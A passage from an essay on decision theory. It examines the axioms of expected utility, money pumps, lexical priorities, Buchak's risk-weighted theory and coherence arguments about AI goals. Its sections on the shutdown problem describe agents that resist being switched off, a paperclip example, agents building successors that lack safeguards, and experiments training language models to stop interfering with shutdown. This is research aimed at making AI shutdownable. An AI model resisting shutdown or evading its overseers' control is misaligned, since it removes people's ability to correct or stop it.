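Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so they depend on this argument, as does the coherence argument. The theorems that alignment researchers cite don't show that agents that break the axioms lose out, though these researchers have often written as if they did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and neither is the statistician Leonard Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy maximizes expected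 utility for some assignment of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Anyone who wants to derive Completeness from the avoidance of loss therefore has to rely on money pumps and their premises.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley replies that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. A simple plan is never to take an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. The woman may still swap A+ for B, but she then refuses A because she likes it less than the A+ she gave up. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

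The same rule prevents the money pump with four offers. An agent that has refused B will not later take B less $1, and an agent that has refused A less $1 will not take A less $2. The agent can therefore expect to end up with A or B if it refuses the first offer, so it has no reason to pay a dollar.

The rule would not force an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its options. Suppose the agent has turned down A, now faces B and C, and likes B less than A. The rule forbids B, so the agent must take C. This would be a problem if it liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it would also like C less than A. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so the agent would have taken A in the first place.

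Petersen turns the idea into a formal choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent identifies the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and follows any that was not worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the outcomes. Petersen also shows that the reference to earlier points is essential, because a similar agent that uses backward induction without it can still end up with something worse than it could have had.

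The rule has drawbacks because it makes an agent's choices depend on its past. If two agents with identical preferences both hold B and are offered A, the one that gave up A+ must refuse, while the one that started with B may accept. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing its history, and the agent has to keep a record of what it has refused, which a maximizer doesn't need. Gustafsson considers this kind of dependence on the past irrational. Thornley answers that it hardly matters to an engineer whether a machine is irrational in this sense, as long as it can stick to a plan.

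What an agent starts with can also affect what it chooses. Some theorists suppose that an agent with a preference gap between two options keeps the one it already has. Such an agent never trades in a circle, but if the gap is between being an accountant and being a lumberjack, it stays in whichever career it started in. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo, and he assumes that the agent picks at random. The rule about past refusals is less conservative, since it lets an agent leave A+ for B, but the agent's starting point still limits what it will accept later.

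A more serious objection is that capable agents might not keep their gaps. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) treats an agent with gaps as a group of smaller agents, each with its own utility function. In the woman's case, one might care about pay and the other about fresh air. If each can veto any change, they often block each other. They would do better to make a contract in which each gives way where it has little to lose, in return for getting its way where it has much to gain. A group bound by such contracts acts on a single ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps will tend to modify themselves, or bind themselves in advance, until the gaps have closed.

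Petersen considers a related worry, that following Dynamic Strong Maximality through enough choices would gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and Eric Chen reply that, for an agent that knows which choices lie ahead, settling on a plan is different from having a preference. They imagine a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, one can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have gone the other way. Petersen also proves that, for an agent that doesn't know which choices lie ahead, some options remain unranked however many choices it makes. These results cover the effect of the choice rule on preferences, but they don't address Wentworth and Lorell's prediction that an agent will deliberately rewrite its own preferences because it expects to gain.

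### Agents with gaps by design

Thornley thinks that engineers should create gaps on purpose, in order to solve the shutdown problem: how to build a capable agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. An agent that ranks all its possible futures will nearly always prefer either a longer run or a shorter one. It could be indifferent, but the slightest improvement to one of the runs would break the tie. A gap can survive such improvements. Thornley therefore proposes to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a similar structure for other contexts.)

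Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He argues that a competent agent in the real world never faces a choice between a run certain to be short and one certain to be long, because each of its options gives at least some probability to every length. An agent that doesn't care about length will then compare options length by length, and will never sacrifice anything to move probability from one length to another. This argument addresses the concern that such an agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

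His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it:

| Option | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Resisting loses it one paperclip but makes the longer run much more likely. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because it does better by doing so, however long the run turns out to be.

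When neither option is better at every length, Thornley derives a fuller rule, under which the agent adds up each option's expected utilities for the different lengths and ignores how probable the lengths are. Allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. An agent that follows this rule is rather like a maximizer that is certain it cannot affect when it will be switched off. Thornley notes that such agents' preferences are complete in deployment. The missing rankings are between whole runs of different lengths, and the agent never has to choose between those.

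The argument rests on the assumption that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, with some exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because the site was convenient. Or it might treat having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect ten paperclips in that case instead of two, compared with four if it allowed shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would probably fail. The structure of the agent's preferences also doesn't guarantee that it won't build other agents that lack its gaps. He expects such attempts to be fairly easy to notice, because the agent would not spend resources to conceal them.

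### Training for neutrality

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), devised a reward that encourages random choice and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds, small maps divided into squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks. Their agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown, which makes the run longer. Each agent plays the same map 32 times and cannot tell which run lengths it chose before. The more often it has chosen a length, the smaller its reward for choosing that length again. Its best policy is to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible in each run.

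In the June 2026 version of the paper, agents trained by two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on new maps for randomness between lengths, where 1 is an even split. They also collected a larger share of the available coins than agents with an ordinary reward, by 11% and 18%. This share counts only the coins available within the length the agent chose, so choosing a short run with few coins doesn't lower it.

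Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama 78.9%. Afterwards both probabilities were close to 50%, and both models almost always avoided the bad runs.

A harder test used 500 problems of a kind the models had not trained on. In these problems, interfering with shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as in the paperclip example. Training reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of problems where interfering was the most likely response fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

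This is a substantial change, but Thornley's theory requires an agent that never gives anything up to affect its shutdown, and these models still gave interference a probability of nearly a quarter or more. Llama also became reluctant to interfere even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It may have learned a general aversion to touching the shutdown controls rather than the neutrality the theory describes. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, and Cullen and colleagues have yet to test the method on agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

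*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), the fullest recent criticism, argues that neutrality makes an agent less useful to its user. Thorstad imagines a gridworld in which pressing the button gives the agent time to reach far more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but the neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins it could gain, so the loss has no upper limit. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

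Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. That answers the charge of bad reasoning but not the complaint about what the user loses, since the user may well prefer the longer run. Thornley shows that a neutral agent can still make long-term investments. It will forgo a dollar now for three dollars later, however likely it is to be switched off in between, but it would not spend any money to avoid breaking down.

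Thorstad also doubts that an agent needs preference gaps to accept shutdown. In arguing that the shutdown problem is difficult, Thornley assumes that an agent cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cared about human wishes could similarly treat an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on would be harmful, and it wouldn't need preference gaps to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes the opposite view. The crux is whether engineers can reliably make an agent care about human wishes. Thornley intends the gaps as a safeguard in case they can't.

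### The exclusion and justification tests

Completeness fails the exclusion test unless every gap in a ranking is a mistake, and the money pump argument doesn't show that every gap is one. A woman who cannot rank forestry against accountancy loses nothing by it if she remembers what she has turned down. The axiom allows her to value any particular good, and to weigh pay against fresh air in any proportion, but it doesn't allow her to leave the proportion open. In practice, a hiring program with a complete ranking would choose between two candidates, Arun and Bing, by itself, and the committee would never learn that the case was hard.

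The result of the justification test depends on what the defender is trying to show. To show that rational agents have complete preferences, Gustafsson needs the premise that the path to a decision is irrelevant. Someone who thinks a past refusal or promise can bear on what she should do next will reject that premise, and her disagreement is at least partly about what matters. The defender could include the past in the description of the outcome, so that "A after giving up A+" and plain "A" count as different outcomes. But the woman might then prefer keeping B to "A after giving up A+", and the money pump would no longer work against her.

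A forecast that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences needs evidence that training or self-modification removes gaps in their preferences, but it needs no premise about what matters. In the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, training did the reverse. Both language models began with a clear preference for longer runs, but after training they chose long and short runs almost equally often.

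## Continuity and independence: absolute priorities and attitudes to risk

An agent that ranks every pair of options may still fail to be a maximizer, because maximization also requires two axioms that restrict how the agent treats risk. Continuity rules out giving one consideration absolute priority over another. Independence rules out some kinds of caution and concern for fairness.

### A duty that nothing outweighs

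Suppose Ruth believes that she must never kill an innocent person, and that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of doing so. In the worst of three outcomes, she kills an innocent person; in the middle one, nothing happens; and in the best, she kills nobody and a million people recover from an illness. Continuity requires that some lottery between the worst and best outcomes be exactly as good, by Ruth's preferences, as the middle one. But she likes a lottery less than the middle outcome if it carries any chance of killing, and a lottery with no such chance is just the best outcome, which she likes more. So no assignment of a single number to each outcome can make her a maximizer.

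Philosophers call such a priority lexical because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters are the same. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) describes a model that gives each outcome two numbers. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The agent averages each number separately, compares options by their average for death, and uses the average for headaches only to break a tie.

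The lexical rule works better than giving death an infinitely negative utility. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-10-million chance of killing the patient. With infinite utilities, all three drugs are equally bad, since any fraction of infinity is still infinite. With pairs of numbers, the last drug is best. An agent that follows the lexical rule ranks every option and satisfies Transitivity and Independence, so Continuity is the only axiom it breaks.

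### Driving to the pharmacy

Defenders of Continuity reply that everyone accepts small risks of death for convenience. Smith imagines a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, with a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone. Driving scores (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so under the lexical rule the driver should stay at home, even if a thousand friends had headaches. Hardly anyone follows such a rule in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that perhaps every action carries some risk of killing an innocent person.

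That is a powerful objection to Ruth's view, but people who believe in an absolute duty can avoid it by weakening their view in several ways. One way is to apply the duty only when a death is certain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost nothing is certain, so the duty would almost never apply.

They could also ignore risks below some threshold, but small risks add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two skiers who will each set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots them. Suppose it is permissible to kill a would-be murderer but never an innocent person, each skier has a 6% chance of being innocently unaware of the danger, and the threshold is 10%. Shooting either skier alone is then permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%, so killing both with a single bullet is impermissible.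 Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable.

Another possibility is to forbid only intentional killing, which would excuse the driver. Huemer replies that one can intend to harm a person without being sure whether the person is innocent, as courts do when they punish defendants.

The most successful way to weaken an absolute duty stays within expected utility theory. Suppose killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, and the utility of saving lives rises with the number saved but never reaches 100. An agent with these utilities will never choose certain killing, however many lives it would save, but will accept a risk of killing of just under 10% if enough lives are at stake. The agent also satisfies all four axioms. Continuity therefore allows a duty that no gain can outweigh when the killing is certain, but rules out the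 stricter duty that no gain can outweigh however unlikely the killing is.

Whether Continuity fails the exclusion test depends on whether Ruth's stricter view is reasonable. The example of the drive suggests that it isn't, but only given the moral judgement that curing a headache is worth a tiny risk to a stranger's life. This defence of Continuity therefore uses a premise about what matters, even if nearly everyone accepts that premise.

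Someone who believes in duties may also object to how expected utility theory treats luck. Recklessly endangering a person arguably wrongs them even if, by luck, no harm results. But the theory gives "nobody is hurt" the same utility whether it was certain or lucky, unless the theorist counts these as different outcomes. This follows from Independence, which keeps the value of an outcome from depending on what else might have happened.

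### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that lead many people to violate Independence. In a common version, a ticket drawn at random from 100 determines the prize:

| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
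| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees them a million dollars. They also prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has the bigger prize. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides of the first comparison, and 0.89 × u(0) from both sides of the second, gives:

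A over B: 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

D over C: 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1)

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. A curved utility function, which can explain many ordinary cases of caution, is no help here.

The table shows why Independence forbids the pattern. On the last 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. On the other 89, both options in each pair pay the same, so Independence requires the chooser to ignore them. People who prefer A and D can answer that the 89 tickets matter because they determine whether there is a safe option to give up. A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the choice so that the preferences fit the theory.

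### Tossing a coin for the medicine

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different difficulty in 1967, in a comment on a theorem by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had derived a form of utilitarianism from little more than expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that an option is better if it gives every person a better prospect. His result bears directly on neutrality because expected utility theory, which is supposed to be neutral about ends, yields a definite moral theory when combined with two fairly modest-sounding moral premises.

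Diamond thought Independence was the premise to give up. In a version of his example, a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two equally needy patients, Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin, because that gives both of them a chance. Independence doesn't allow this preference. Suppose we mix each of the first two options with an equal chance of "Ben gets it". "Ann gets it" becomes the coin toss, while "Ben gets it" still gives Ben the medicine for certain. The doctor was indifferent before the mixing, so she must be indifferent afterwards, and the coin toss can be no better than giving the medicine to Ben.

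She could count "Ben gets it after a fair toss" and "Ben gets it by decree" as different outcomes, although how freely a theorist may redefine outcomes is a general problem. Unless she does, Independence rules out a reasonable concern with fair procedures.

### Buchak's risk function

Lara Buchak has developed the best-known theory that permits the Allais preferences. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she describes a man choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so a maximizer joins the start-up.

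One can calculate the same figure by adding up improvements. The man is sure of getting at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. This gives 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. Expected utility theory weights each improvement by exactly the probability of getting it. Buchak replaces that probability with a function of it, r, which represents the agent's attitude to risk. With utilities ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility of an option is:

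REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, and so on. The function r never falls as the probability rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p. If r(p) = p², improvements that the agent might not get count for less. A fair coin toss for a utility of 100 or 0 is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, rather than its expected utility of 50. The start-up is worth 3.10, so a man with this attitude takes the stable job. If r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88 and he joins it.

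The function p² also permits the Allais preferences. Suppose the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2. Option A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.990, so the agent chooses A. Option C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so it chooses D.

Buchak objects that standard theory fixes how much an agent may care about how good and bad results are spread across an option's possible outcomes. Two people could agree on the value and probability of every outcome, yet one might care more about what happens if things go badly. The theory requires both to use the same weights. She thinks anyone pursuing their values under uncertainty must settle on some attitude to risk, even if r(p) = p turns out to be the right one.

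This doesn't quite refute the careful version of the neutrality claim. Buchak herself treats attitudes to risk as part of reasoning about means, so a defender could say that Independence restricts only how people pursue their ends. Tarsney already allows for this when he concedes that maximizing is a substantive assumption about instrumental rationality. The defence works less well for Diamond's doctor, who may value a fair procedure for its own sake.

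### Choosing in stages

Defenders of Independence argue that people who violate it do badly when they choose in stages. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers an argument of this kind that Briggs makes about Rhoda, an agent with r(p) = p². With the utilities above, Rhoda prefers A to B. Suppose that, before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ticket is one of the 89 and to pay her a dollar for listening.

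- If it is one of the 89, A and B both pay a million, so it doesn't matter which she picks.
- If it isn't, she faces a choice between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million. The second is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, so she takes it.

Rhoda can foresee that if she listens, she will end up with B and a dollar. She likes that less than A, so she turns down free information and a free dollar. Yet listening and then choosing A regardless would have given her A and a dollar.

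Buchak replies that the force of this objection depends on what a person is. If Rhoda is a single agent who acts over time, she can resolve to listen and then choose A, and carry out that plan. If she is more like a series of people who each decide only for the present moment, then A with a dollar was never available to any of them, because the present Rhoda can't choose for the later one. Two people are not necessarily irrational if they get a worse result than they could have had by cooperating. Buchak sees no good reason to hold both that Rhoda can't bind herself and that she should have had the dollar.

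As with the money pump against incomplete preferences, much depends on whether an agent may stick to a plan it would no longer choose. But on Buchak's reply, the agent must sometimes either bind itself or refuse free information, a choice that a maximizer never faces.

### Moving risk into the outcomes

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew is more conciliatory. In *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), he accepts Buchak's view of which preferences are rational but rejects her rule for combining utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. In one argument, he treats an option's value as an estimate of the utility it will actually produce. Consider a bet that pays 100 on heads and another that pays 100 on tails. A maximizer values each at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other nothing, so the maximizer's squared errors add up to 50²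 + 50² = 5,000 and Rhoda's to 75² + 25² = 6,250.

Buchak answers that Rhoda doesn't regard all errors as equal, because she cares more about being right when the result is bad. Anyone who assumes that errors matter equally in good and bad cases has already assumed much of what the two theories disagree about. So by the justification test, the argument from accuracy needs a premise about which errors matter.

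In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew proposes assigning utilities to outcomes together with the acts that produce them. Winning 100 on a coin toss then counts as a different outcome from simply receiving 100. For Rhoda, he multiplies the utility of the win by r(0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, which reduces it to 50, and the utility of the loss by (1 − r(0.5))/0.5 = 1.5, which leaves it at 0. The expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, the same value as in Buchak's theory. The method works for every preference her theory permits.

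Buchak once objected that redescription either fails to assign consistent utilities or leaves them almost unconstrained. She now grants that Pettigrew's version avoids both faults, but argues that it mixes up two separate attitudes and that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognizable in the agent's preferences. In the coin toss, for example, adding 100 to every utility shouldn't change anything. The sure outcomes are then worth 100 and 200. Under Pettigrew's method, losing the toss is worth 1.5 × 100 = 150 and winning it is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, so losing now ranks above winning.

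She also objects that the proposal attaches value to a combination of means and ends. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably do this already. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he notes that someone may think a prisoner's death is worse if they kill the prisoner themselves than if a firing squad does.

If Pettigrew is right, expected utility theory can accommodate Rhoda, but only because it no longer requires her choices between sums of money to satisfy Independence. Those choices then have to satisfy only Buchak's weaker restrictions.

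### Rival rules have axioms too

Expected utility theory is appealing partly because it follows from a short list of general principles that mention no particular goods, but so do its rivals. Buchak derives her rule from axioms strictly weaker than the standard ones. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek 2010) also derives its rule from axioms, and that rule looks quite unlike an average.

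A quantile maximizer ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and judges the option by the outcome at a fixed position in the ranking. At position 0.5, for example, it compares medians. Suppose a patient can have eight more years of life for certain, or a treatment with a 60% chance of ten years and a 40% chance of immediate death. The treatment yields six years on average, but its median is ten, so a median maximizer chooses it. An agent that used position 0.3 would refuse it. Rostek treats the position as a measure of how much downside risk the agent will tolerate. At 0, the agent judges every option by its worst possible outcome, and at 1 by its best.

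Rostek characterizes this rule with five axioms. Under the central one, every option has a pivotal event, and changing the outcomes outside that event makes no difference as long as those better than the pivotal outcome stay better and those worse stay worse. The axioms don't refer to money, lives or any other particular good. Yet a median maximizer doesn't care whether the unlucky 40% of patients die at once or live for seven more years. Few people would call that neutral, so having axioms is not enough to make a rule neutral.

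Quantile maximization is less demanding than expected utility theory in one respect, because it needs only a ranking of outcomes. Rostek suggests using it where the gaps between outcomes have no clear size, as with careers or school grades, and warns against using it where the spread of outcomes matters. (Despite the similar name, a quantilizer is something else: it picks at random from a top fraction of actions.)

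### One chance in a billion

A separate problem arises when utilities have no upper limit, because a large enough prize can then make up for any nonzero probability, however small. Philosophers call this fanaticism. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize with a utility of 10¹² has an expected utility of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000. A maximizer prefers this gamble to a certain utility of 900, although the gamble will almost surely yield nothing.

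Not every version of expected utility theory permits unbounded utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to lotteries with finitely many prizes, allow both bounded and unbounded utility functions. Savage's full set of axioms, which also covers options with infinitely many possible outcomes, requires utility to be bounded. One reason to want a bound is that, without one, an agent could face a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a utility of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the agent would prefer the lottery to every prize it could win. With a bound, some chances are too small to justify giving up a sure gain, however large the prize. For example, if no utility can exceed 10,000 and losing has a utility of 0, no chance below 9% is worth giving up a certain utility of 900.

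Caution about risk doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rhoda gives a one-in-a-billion chance a weight of 10⁻¹⁸, so that chance at a prize of 10¹² is worth only a millionth of a unit to her. But the same chance at 10²¹ is worth 1,000, and she gives up the certain 900 for it. A median maximizer ignores the prize however large it is. A maximizer could also disregard tiny probabilities, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and many negligible risks can add up to a serious one.

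A bound is easy to accept for money, since a person can spend only so much. It is harder to accept for other people's lives, because saving a third person doesn't seem less important after saving two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an argument for taking long shots. In its example, one option is certain to help one person, picked at random from a million, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of helping all of them, each slightly more than the one person would have been helped. Each person has the same chance of receiving help either way and would receive more under the second option, so each should prefer it, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

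Versions of the theory that require utility to be bounded exclude the recognizable moral view that each life counts equally and that one should always maximize the expected number of lives saved. Versions without a bound allow this view, but anyone who holds it must be willing to give up saving any number of people for certain in exchange for an arbitrarily small chance of saving a large enough number.

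## Can any set of values be written as a utility function?

A theorist can rescue several of the values that seemed to break the axioms by describing outcomes in more detail. The doctor who would rather toss a coin for the medicine satisfies Independence if "Ben gets it after a fair toss" and "Ben gets it by decree" count as different outcomes. Pettigrew's redescription does much the same for people who are cautious about risk. Perhaps a utility function can express any values whatever, once the outcomes are detailed enough. That would vindicate the neutrality claim, but it leads to a dilemma:

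1. An axiom can forbid a pattern of choices only if the same outcome turns up in more than one of them. Choosing tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea breaks Transitivity only if the tea in the first choice is the same thing as the tea in the last.
2. Either any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, or only some differences are.
3. If any difference is enough, every pattern of choices satisfies the axioms, and calling an agent a maximizer tells us nothing about what it will do.
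4. If only some differences are enough, the theorist needs a rule for picking them out.
5. Such a rule settles which differences an agent may reasonably care about, which is a judgement about what matters.

If all five steps hold, the maximizing frame is either empty or not neutral. Most of the dispute is about steps 3 and 5.

### A robot that only twitches

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, supports step 3 with a construction that turns any behaviour into maximization. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history. We can then define a utility function that rewards the agent for doing whatever it does anyway:

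U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that twitches for ten steps collects 10. Any other behaviour over those ten steps would collect less, so the robot is a perfect maximizer of this function. (If some other action could prolong the robot's life, the function must also pay nothing after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the robot might do better by giving up one point now to gain fifty later.)

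Shah gives two more examples, an agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A" and one that follows a table of randomly generated actions. Both are maximizers in this sense, and nobody can exploit them, since they hardly seem to want anything a trader could take away. They could even be intelligent. A robot might predict the world very accurately without its predictions affecting how it twitches.

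All of this is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In Shah's construction each action leads with certainty to one history, so the axioms about lotteries have nothing to apply to, and an observer can always satisfy Transitivity by ranking the history the agent chose above the others. The theorem constrains behavior more if the outcomes are states (snapshots of the world at one time), because the same state can turn up in many choices. But Shah points out that utility functions over states can't capture everything people care about, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have one.

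Shah disputes the inference from "advanced AI will be coherent" to "advanced AI will pursue goals, and will be dangerous if they are slightly wrong". The warning that slightly wrong utility functions are dangerous already presupposes that the AI pursues a goal. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, wrongly giving 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe is a small error with small consequences. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed machines, but that is a claim about what people will do and does not follow from the axioms.

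This result only partly helps defenders of neutrality. If outcomes can be described in unlimited detail, the frame fits every behaviour. It then passes the exclusion test, because it rules out nobody's values. But because it fits every behaviour, it can't be used on its own to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

Adrian Piper brings a similar charge against utility maximization as a theory of human action, arguing in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that as a universal principle it is either vacuous or inconsistent. One of Piper's examples is Reginald, a mole in a local government office whose assigned end is to obstruct its work as fully as possible. If everyone who achieves what they intend counts as efficient, Reginald is most efficient when the office is least efficient, and the word no longer distinguishes one way of acting from another. If efficiency means something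 narrower, Piper considers it a value like any other, which an agent may rationally reject in favour of trustworthiness or beneficence. This is plausible for efficiency in the everyday sense of getting the most for the least, but less convincing for the formal rule of maximizing utility, since a utility function can give trustworthiness any weight.

### Two replies to Shah

Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks Shah misses a connection between maximizing and having goals. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. A short program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the universe, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one that Shah's function rewards, but it would be far longer and no more accurate. A chess program is different, because most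 people predict its moves best by asking what they would do if they wanted to win.

This explains why Shah's function seems like a cheat. It is useless for prediction, since one has to know what the robot will do before writing the function. The criterion also doesn't seem to favour any particular values. It selects short descriptions for an epistemic reason, which is that they predict well. A complicated goal can still meet the criterion if a mechanical description would be longer.

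Simplicity is less helpful as an argument that intelligent machines will have goals. Shah replied to Fernandez that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet they shouldn't worry about laptops taking over. Measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior avoids this dependence on the observer, but someone still has to show that the shortest description of an advanced AI involves a goal. Simplicity also rules out only some of Shah's examples. If an agent receives one of two signals at each step, a table covering every history of 300 steps needs 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build an agent with a random table of that size. But the twitching robot and the agent that likes the letter "A" need only a few lines of code.

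Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we also can't use simplicity to determine a system's goal unless we know how competent it is. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing well. Both descriptions fit the same moves and are about equally short.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah considers only what is logically possible, when he should consider what is likely. Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent from outside without being so. For example, two parked cars might each hold a couple. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other is stuck arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive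 off once the argument is over.

Grace gives the example of a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, $1 more than at the start, for a membership that excludes the extra classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence of choices above all others. But if the assistant prefers good memberships and low bills and weighs them inconsistently, both it and the people who built it have a reason to change it, and competitors that waste less may drive it out of the market. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, since an agent that stops working against itself has more effect on the world.

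This answer is better than the appeal to simplicity because it identifies a mechanism, but the mechanism depends on the system already caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Grace thinks AI systems will probably start out this way and become more consistent in pursuing those things. Training could make this true, since a system graded on later results will score badly if it keeps returning to where it started, but coherence doesn't require it. As Grace acknowledges, an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, although a user who thinks thirteen is too much may want to change it.

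In another of Grace's examples, a creature is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, and probably ends up valuing the red ball at exactly twelve. This indifference is a preferential gap, and agents that remember what they turned down can keep such gaps without losing anything. Grace concludes only that there is some pressure, of unknown strength. Humans have been under this pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices.

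In effect, both replies to Shah restrict the outcomes to those that figure in a good prediction of the agent or in its actual motives. This makes the frame informative again and moves the dispute to step 5, because someone now has to say which differences between outcomes are real.

### Maurice's holidays

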